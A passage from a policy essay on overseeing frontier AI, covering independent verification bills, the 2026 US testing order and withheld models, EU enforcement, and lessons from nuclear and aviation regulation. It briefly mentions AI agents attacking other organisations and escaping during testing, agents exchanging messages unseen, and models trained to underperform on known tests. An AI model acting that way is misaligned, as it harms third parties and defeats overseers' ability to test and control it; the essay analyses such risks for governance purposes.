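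Connecticut chose a small pilot with a weaker benefit. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help developers in court without fully protecting them. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes a four-year pilot in which companies can earn seals of approval. Fathom places the pilot in section 47 of HB 5222, which became the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a 153-page law that also covers unrelated subjects.

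Because the scheme is voluntary, the developers that apply are likely to be the ones most confident of passing, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence about the industry as a whole. More useful evidence will be how often the IVOs refuse or withdraw a certificate, and whether certified products cause fewer complaints than similar uncertified ones.

Virginia has been more cautious still. In spring 2026, Governor Abigail Spanberger signed a law that requires the state's technology and science commission to study IVOs but does not set up a scheme.

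### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan for compulsory verification is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July with three co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The July text sets different duties for developers of different sizes. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows that framework. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial stake in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the audit's result.

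A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also retain a licensed IVO. The IVO has a harder job than the auditor because it must judge whether the framework is good enough. A developer that followed an inadequate framework could pass the audit but fail the IVO's assessment. The assessment includes models the developer uses only internally, so it would have applied to OpenAI's main model in the Hugging Face incident.

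To get a licence, a would-be IVO must show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. Once hired, it can demand unredacted records, interviews with staff and access to systems. The bill then sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time | At least every six months |
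| The developer tells the IVO how it will respond to recommended fixes | 14 days after receiving the report |
| The IVO gives its opinion on that response | 7 days later |
| The developer sends the government the key findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted report | 30 days after receiving the report |
| The IVO warns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | 7 days after reaching that view |
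| The IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce | As soon as practicable, and within 72 hours |

Reporting to the developer and the government at the same time is a sensible rule because it prevents the developer from softening the report before the government sees it. The seven-day warning also addresses one of the main weaknesses of certificates, which is that they stay in force after the facts they were based on have changed.

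The IVO can recommend fixes and state that the developer's response is inadequate, but it cannot stop a model. The bill sets no penalty for refusing a recommended fix, although the department's regulations could make some corrective action compulsory. The Secretary may suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the danger is both catastrophic and imminent. A serious weakness that might lead to disaster in a year would probably not qualify.

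The bill's test of safety also leaves much to judgment. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Even if two honest IVOs agreed on the chance of such an incident, they could disagree about the benefits of a model that might speed up medical research, and the developer could then hire the one that expects greater benefits.

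Writing for accountants, Jim Germer (2026) criticizes the July bill on different grounds. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, he argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but this helps only if somebody recorded the important decisions. The PIP case supports his argument because invoices written for ordinary business reasons were better evidence than anything the company prepared for its inspectors.

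Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Targeted News Service, she released a summary of the new version on 19 November 2026 and promised the full text later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version still relies on IVOs, sets no binding federal safety standards, and leaves stronger state laws in force. Obernolte had not formally joined it by 4 December. That may reflect a disagreement about state laws, since Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the July bill, had praised that version for setting uniform national standards (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

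Even if Congress passed the July version tomorrow, the first IVO reports could be two years away. The department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules. Developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, which would then have up to six months to report.

### Legal protection for the verifiers

The July bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury, so a business that lost $1 billion could recover nothing from the IVO. Victims or their representatives can sue for wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Carelessness is not enough, and an IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance has not committed wilful misconduct under the bill.

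Without some limit on liability, the best-qualified organisations might refuse the work, because a firm with 50 employees could not survive a claim for a billion-dollar disaster and insurers are already trying to avoid AI risks. But this bill's protection also removes much of the penalty for a false pass, and Schmitt's claim against a careless certifier would fail at once under it.

The main remaining penalty is the loss of a licence. The department must revoke it if a model that the IVO verified falls short of the required level of safety, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This is a serious threat to a firm whose whole business depends on the licence, and it gives the IVO a good reason to record problems in writing. But if only three firms had licences, revoking one would leave developers without enough verifiers,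 and the department might look for a reason not to do it.

A better compromise would be to cap an IVO's liability for honest mistakes at an amount it could insure, and leave it fully liable for reckless ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that if developers were liable for severe harm, with no blanket protection, neglecting their other duties would have consequences.

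### Whether competition makes verifiers better

Supporters of private verification usually argue first that it can adapt quickly. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The EU had to postpone its rules because its standards were so late, which supports this argument. An IVO could change its tests when a new kind of model appeared, and under the FRONTIER Act it would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

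Another argument, made by Hadfield and by Freedman, who runs Fathom, is that METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the large audit firms already have much of the necessary knowledge and lack only a system that requires and rewards its use. Hadfield and Freedman have promoted IVOs for years, but the skills they describe do exist. It is less certain that these organisations could get licences, because the bill requires independence from the AI industry. METR's staff have social ties to AI companies, which could be a problem.

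The argument from competition is weaker. Mansbach expects rival IVOs to develop better tests, in what she calls a race to the top. That could happen if buyers, insurers or judges could tell strict certificates from lenient ones and rewarded the strict ones. But the developer usually chooses and pays the IVO, and may only want to pass. A developer like that would need to find only one lenient IVO, just as GAO's undercover investigators needed only one careless review board to get approval.

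The government could make leniency less profitable by setting a common minimum standard and publishing each IVO's record of refusals. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate to make independent audits compulsory and let the government set binding safety standards. Private firms could still do the testing, but they could not attract clients by lowering the standard. The July FRONTIER Act would also help, because it lets the department order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like a back-check in Gujarat. This would work best if a different IVO did the extra assessment.

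The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether a market is necessary. There are only about five frontier labs, and it suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Healthy competition seems unlikely in a market with so few buyers. A public agency would not need to please the labs, but it would have to recruit the same scarce experts on government pay and stay independent of the politicians who control its budget.

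## Governments as evaluators and gatekeepers

Some governments test frontier models themselves instead of leaving the work to private verifiers. The best-known public testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency; the UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's technology department; and the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models and is the only one of the three that can make a developer cooperate.

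### Testing by agreement and testing by law

CAISI and the UK institute test unreleased models because developers let them. An agreement can give testers a model weeks before the public gets it, without a legal fight over each request. But the developer decides how much access to offer, and the UK institute could not have insisted on more than its few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like METR, a public tester that depends on developers' goodwill might also get less access to the next model if it writes a harsh report.

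The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a risk of large-scale harm, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But a company facing a possible fine will probably let its lawyers answer questions that its engineers would have answered more fully.

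The same body can use both agreements and legal powers to test models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. That was two months before the Commission could have used its legal powers. Testers need neither if a developer publishes its model's weights. In 2025 CAISI downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested them on its own servers.

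| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A government decision and agreements with developers | A government decision and agreements with developers | The AI Act |
| Access to unpublished material | What the developer agrees to | What the developer agrees to | Whatever the Commission can legally demand |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict a model in the EU or withdraw it from the market |
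| Publication | Some evaluations | Research and some test results | Must protect trade secrets |

Developers can release general-purpose models in the EU without prior approval from the AI Office, though the Commission can act afterwards. The US government went further in 2026 and held back three models, although CAISI has no power to block a release.

### What the June order set up

President Trump signed the executive order behind the US testing system on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic had announced Mythos and warned of its hacking ability. According to the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the system works like this:

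1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include power companies or banks, which could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals do.

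The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the head of the standards agency, but the NSA decides which models the system covers. The tests are also narrow, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping people make biological weapons would not qualify as a covered model based on them.

An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI" that would approve models before release, but both the draft and the final order rejected this. Section 3(c) of the final order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

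This disclaimer covers only the section that sets up the testing system, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, its control over exports of sensitive technology.

### Three models held back

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic has to withdraw them |
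| 26 June | OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's two models return |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| 3 August | A White House official says the details of the voluntary tests are final |

Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the June measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using it. Under export law, giving a foreigner access to a technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. A chatbot company cannot easily check every customer's nationality, which is probably why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone's access to the models.

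Before the launch, OpenAI showed the government its plans and described the model's abilities. At the government's request, it then limited the first release to partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as soon as it could.

Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 had a limited release for 12. These delays are short compared with the time it takes to approve a new drug. But the government had not published a standard that any of the models had failed, so other developers could not tell from these cases what their next models would have to pass.

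### Why critics call this licensing

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. He accepts that no single step created a licence and bases his argument on the sequence of events. After the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, he says, OpenAI had good reason to treat the next request as an order. When the government later gave its approval, the "voluntary" process had the main features of a licensing system.

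People with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, treats the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as confirming a prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that it would lead to involuntary pre-approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic itself has argued that governments should be able to block unsafe models, so the dispute is largely about procedure.

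This is not strictly licensing, because no US law requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, and OpenAI could legally have refused the request. It may have had its own reasons to agree, such as wanting good relations with the government, a large customer, or sharing its worry about hackers. Conner's claim would be best tested if a developer refused a request and released its model anyway. If the government then did nothing, it would be accurate to call the process "voluntary".

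The lack of a statute matters even if the pressure works just as well without one, because a licensing statute would normally include criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The June order expressly creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer cannot use it to demand a decision by the thirtieth day. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes this reliance on broad executive discretion, without ordinary rulemaking, as typical of how the administration governs.

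Others criticise the order for being too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that it created the framework for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. This is compatible with Conner's view, since a mandatory system with public rules could restrain developers more reliably than the present one and also restrain the government.

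### The framework that nobody may read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. When they had finished, a White House official gave no immediate details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

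Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says the group acted because the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but the government still declined to produce the key documents.

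Its answer came on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of what the government found and kept back:

| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and internal deliberation or legal advice |
| A May draft of the executive order, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
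| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law and commercial confidentiality |

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact hacking tests could train a model to do badly on them, and the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists. Knowing how long a review lasts or how a developer can contest a decision seems less likely to help a hacker. The government says it cannot safely separate and release any part of the 60 pages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim.

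The secret partner lists may matter most. A company that gets a powerful model a month early has time to repair its systems, and perhaps to get ahead of its competitors. Conner imagines an administration that gives its own party's national committee early access before an election and denies it to the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have no way to find out.

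### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government has its own interests in AI, even though it doesn't earn money from a model's release as the developer does. It buys models, uses them in war, and wants its own country's companies to win. The June order includes a promise to strengthen America's "global AI dominance", and when the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in 2025, it also asked the centre to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The NSA breaks into foreign computer networks, so it may want to use the same hacking skills that it judges to be dangerous in a model.

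The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how these roles can conflict. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work.

Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about designations of this kind:

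| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| What it considered | A parallel designation under a different law | The Pentagon's designation |
| Result | Unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech | Upheld, by two votes to one |

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. For example, a military unit that relied on Claude could be at risk if the company changed how the model responded to certain orders. The appeals court's majority accepted this argument. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its statements about the proper use of AI, and the California court agreed. The rulings concern separate designations under separate laws, so neither automatically cancels the other.

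The security argument alone doesn't explain why Anthropic was labelled a supply chain risk after a disagreement about terms, since nearly every developer can alter its own models. The Pentagon has good reason to care about control over its tools, and any customer may turn down a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the Pentagon could have bought from someone else without declaring Anthropic a risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

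This dispute began months before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, so it was natural to suspect that the order was a second punishment. The GPT-5.6 case is evidence against that, because OpenAI had signed its own contract for classified military work and the government still asked it to hold back a model. But that was a request made before launch, whereas Anthropic received a legal order after launch. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Without published reasons, neither Anthropic nor the public can tell whether the order was a safety decision or retaliation.

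### Prior approval and evaluators on site

Congress could replace these improvised controls with a law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe two Senate proposals for such a law and the House's FRONTIER Act, which would use licensed private verifiers. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

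Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse the present default by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If Larkfield finished a model in March and the regulator had not decided by June, the model would stay unreleased, much as a drug trial cannot begin until a review board approves it. This would give the regulator strong leverage to demand missing evidence, but a slow or understaffed agency could delay harmless products for months.

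Developers might challenge such a law as a restriction on speech, since courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. A system with clear criteria and quick access to a judge would be easier to defend. Congress would at least have authorised the system, as courts generally expect for powers of great economic and political importance. Conner wants Congress to combine any power to restrict models temporarily with compulsory disclosure and judicial review, and possibly to give itself the power to override a restriction.

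The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This would resemble METR's arrangement at Anthropic, except that a law could protect the evaluators' access if a company disliked their findings. On-site staff could also notice dangers long before a release. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not have applied to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, because that model was for internal research only, but an on-site evaluator might have heard in May that agents were exchanging messages.

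Evaluators who work alongside the same engineers for years may come to share their assumptions. Rotating evaluators could prevent this, but it would waste what they had learned, as it would with auditors.

The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could help a company in Hugging Face's position. It would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in the middle of 2028, and developers might have replaced their models several times by then.

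Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department would leave most of the conflict of interest in place. The same department hosts CAISI, promotes American exports and ordered the controls on Fable and Mythos. Its secretary works for the president. A law could give the new regulator's head a fixed term and require written reasons for every refusal, but those protections would work only if a president who wanted a different decision could not override them.

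### Europe's first enforcement test

The Commission has had statutory power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers since 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

The first targets of enforcement under the EU's AI rules may be OpenAI and Anthropic, over their agents' attacks on other organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both companies and that the Commission had sent them requests for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that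 month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

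The Commission's case would be stronger for any model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, because its developer must assess and reduce serious risks from it. But if the exemption covers everything that happened, the public overseer with the clearest legal powers will have no authority over the stage at which the year's worst known accidents occurred. The EU would have to amend the Act to close that gap.

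The Commission also has outside interests. It wants Europe to develop its own AI industry, and a large fine on an American company could please European rivals and anger a US government that has threatened tariffs over EU digital rules. But it has to act under a published law, and a developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic had no comparable decision to examine when it lost two models in June.

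### Should public bodies do the testing?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems, including those for nuclear safety and the life sciences. They found that the best division of work between public and private bodies depends on how dangerous the industry is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify companies' claims. They conclude that, on all three counts, public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that require access to a model's internals.

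They would leave much of the remaining work to private auditors under public oversight. Checking a company's governance or computer security is already an established business in other industries, and a test that uses only a model's outputs reveals fewer secrets. This division is better than making all evaluation public or all of it private. A government tester does not need the developer's business and can hold classified information about weapons that a private evaluator may never see.

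The advantage disappears if the public body cannot do the work. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU could need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, and people who join may not stay. The main US civil service pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. The UK institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but well below what many applicants could earn at a developer.

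Strict conflict-of-interest rules would make recruitment even harder. Paul Christiano, for example, had to give up any part in CAISI's model evaluations when he joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

A levy on developers could pay for higher salaries for government evaluators, provided that companies could not reduce it after a bad report. Money would do less to protect evaluators' political independence. CAISI's officials, for example, were asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants a favourable result can put pressure on its own employees more easily than on METR, which donors fund.

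The agency that tests a model should probably not also decide whether to block it. One body could measure how well a model hacks and publish what it safely can, while another weighed the danger against the benefits and defended its decision in court. If the roles had been split this way in June, Anthropic could have disputed a test result before a judge, possibly within the 19 days that Fable and Mythos were unavailable.

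## When one organisation builds and polices the same system

The US Commerce Department promotes American AI exports and can also take an American model off the market. An organisation has a combined mandate if it must both get a system built and decide whether it is safe. Nuclear power and aviation have decades of experience with combined mandates, and some proposals for governing advanced AI would create new ones.

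### How a combined mandate distorts decisions

Suppose the managers of Larkfield, the imaginary developer, must decide whether to delay a model for a month of extra tests. The delay would cost the company $200 million. Without it, there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $500 million and the delay is worthwhile. But Larkfield would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. Managers who look only at the company's accounts will release the model without the extra tests, even if they believe everything their safety team tells them.

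An organisation's leaders may not hear about every fault in its system. An engineer who finds one often reports to the person responsible for the schedule, who reports to someone who has promised a launch date. Each of them can honestly decide that the problem is smaller than it looks. By the time the fault is reported to somebody who can stop the launch, it may be one line in a long list of minor issues.

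The organisation also tends to write the standard it has to meet. If a model does badly on a safety test, its managers can revise the test. They may have good technical reasons for doing so, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they do.

A separate regulator has the opposite bias. The public blames it for accidents but seldom for delaying useful products, so it might demand the month's delay even if the expected harm were far below $200 million. Splitting the two jobs doesn't guarantee a good decision, but it forces two organisations to argue about it, and they will probably leave a written record.

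Combined mandates take three main forms:

| Form | Example | Usual reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| A company polices itself | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Nobody else has the access |
| A regulator delegates checks to a company's staff | US aviation regulator and Boeing | The regulator has too few experts |
| A public body promotes or builds a technology and also regulates it | US Atomic Energy Commission | The government wants the technology |

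### The Atomic Energy Commission

In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the work of the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb. A 1954 law required it to continue making nuclear weapons, encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations, and protect the public from the dangers of those stations.

These jobs soon conflicted. A group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. In 1956 the AEC's own committee of safety experts reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners approved construction anyway and withheld the report. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and requiring the AEC to publish its reports on reactor applications. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was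 hurt.

In 1961 the US Atomic Energy Commission tried to separate its work of promoting nuclear power from its work of regulating it. Its regulatory staff stopped reporting to the general manager, who ran the promotional side, and began to report directly to the commissioners. But the commissioners were still responsible for both, and the promotional side kept control of most safety research. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development from 1964, gave priority to a new type, the breeder reactor. The regulators had to ask him for more research on the ordinary reactors that power companies were already buying.

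The consequences were clearest with emergency cooling, which floods a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. During tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the water escaped before it reached the core. The Atomic Energy Commission replied that the model was too crude to represent a real reactor, and issued interim rules. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted those rules. The commission tightened the rules at the end of 1973.

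Alvin Weinberg, the director of the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, had pressed for more attention to safety and left under pressure in 1973. He later recalled that Chet Holifield, a leading member of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. The committee also enthusiastically promoted nuclear power, so staff with doubts had few places to take them.

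### What the 1974 split changed

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. It gave regulation of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and gave weapons and the promotion of nuclear power to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The NRC has five commissioners, no more than three from the same party, who serve five-year terms. The law also gave the NRC a research office, so regulators no longer had to ask the agency promoting nuclear power for experiments.

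Many of the AEC's regulatory staff and rules moved to the NRC. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in March 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulators. It also described a failure that had little to do with promotion. In September 1977, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer both knew about the incident, but nobody effectively warned the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake when a similar valve stuck.

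The Energy Department continued to police its own weapons factories, which the split did not cover. In 1989 the FBI raided the department's Rocky Flats plant near Denver, and the contractor that ran the plant later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Congress had created an outside safety board for the weapons sites in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations.

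More recent critics complain that the NRC is too slow and cautious, as we would expect from the Larkfield example. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. A law can separate a regulator from the agency that promotes nuclear power, but it protects the regulator less well from a president who wants more reactors.

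Japan's nuclear regulator used to be part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, a parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the site. Japan set up a separate regulator in 2012.

### What Boeing's employees did not pass on

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also used to have a legal duty to promote aviation. Congress largely removed that duty in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. But a similar conflict remained, because the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work.

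Since 2009, Boeing had been able to choose which of its employees checked, on the FAA's behalf, whether its designs met the rules. Boeing also paid these employees and decided on their promotions. Around 1,500 people did this work when the 737 MAX was under review, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

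The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these pushed the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving part of the tail. Boeing wanted airlines to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training for pilots, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if that training was needed. Boeing could therefore lose a lot of money if MCAS looked new or dangerous.

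The House transportation committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) and Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department describe several pieces of information that went astray:

| Information | Who had it | Who did not get it |
|---|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic | Boeing, including several employees with FAA duties | The FAA |
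| In 2013, Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, because a "new" function might mean more certification work and training | Boeing, including an employee with FAA duties who agreed | The FAA |
| In 2016, Boeing made MCAS about four times stronger and extended it to low speeds | Boeing engineers and some FAA flight-test staff | The FAA group that decided on pilot training and let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual |
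| In 2017, Boeing found that a warning about conflicting sensors did not work on most MAX planes | Boeing, including an employee with FAA duties | The FAA and airlines, until after the first crash |

The final version of MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the plane's nose down. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

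Boeing's employees had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 company survey cited by the House committee, 39% of respondents with FAA duties reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Individual blame is harder to assign. Boeing admitted in its settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training group, but a jury later acquitted the only one charged.

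The FAA also made a serious mistake with information it did have. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Better reports from Boeing's employees would not necessarily have changed that decision.

### The 2020 aviation law

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The main changes respond closely to what went wrong:

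- The FAA must approve the individual employees who will act for it.
- FAA advisers keep in direct contact with those employees, and company managers may not harass or interfere with them.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of software that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on a new critical feature.
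- Companies can appeal against certification decisions through a formal process, which leaves less room for a private call to a friendly FAA manager.

The law also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's new reporting lines had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish employees through their pay or by putting them first in line for furlough. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. This was a manufacturing fault, whereas the 2020 law mainly addressed design work.

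### One project to build advanced AI

Some people want to put the most advanced AI development into a single national or international project. Their strongest argument is that a project without rivals would lose less by waiting. In the Larkfield example, the $200 million cost of a delay comes largely from competitors, so it would shrink without them. But a national project would still have rivals abroad, and its managers might fear losing to another country even more than Larkfield's managers fear losing customers.

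The Manhattan Project is one popular model for developing advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would and should take charge of such a project. He relies mainly on existing institutions for oversight, such as the courts, Congress and the military chain of command. Those institutions had little control over the Manhattan Project, which most members of Congress funded without knowing what it was. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) later took over the project's work.

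*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international institution that would be the only one in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other such work. MAGIC would put safety first, keep its work highly secure and share the benefits among its members. Joint control by those governments would be the main check on it. The paper deliberately leaves out the detailed rules for enforcing the ban.

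Andrea Miotti's later plan with other co-authors, *A Narrow Path* (2024), separates the functions more clearly. An international commission would set the rules, a laboratory would do the research, and a tribunal would settle disputes. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, prefers several secure laboratories under multilateral oversight to a single one. He argues that this arrangement would be less vulnerable if one laboratory failed or somebody took it over.

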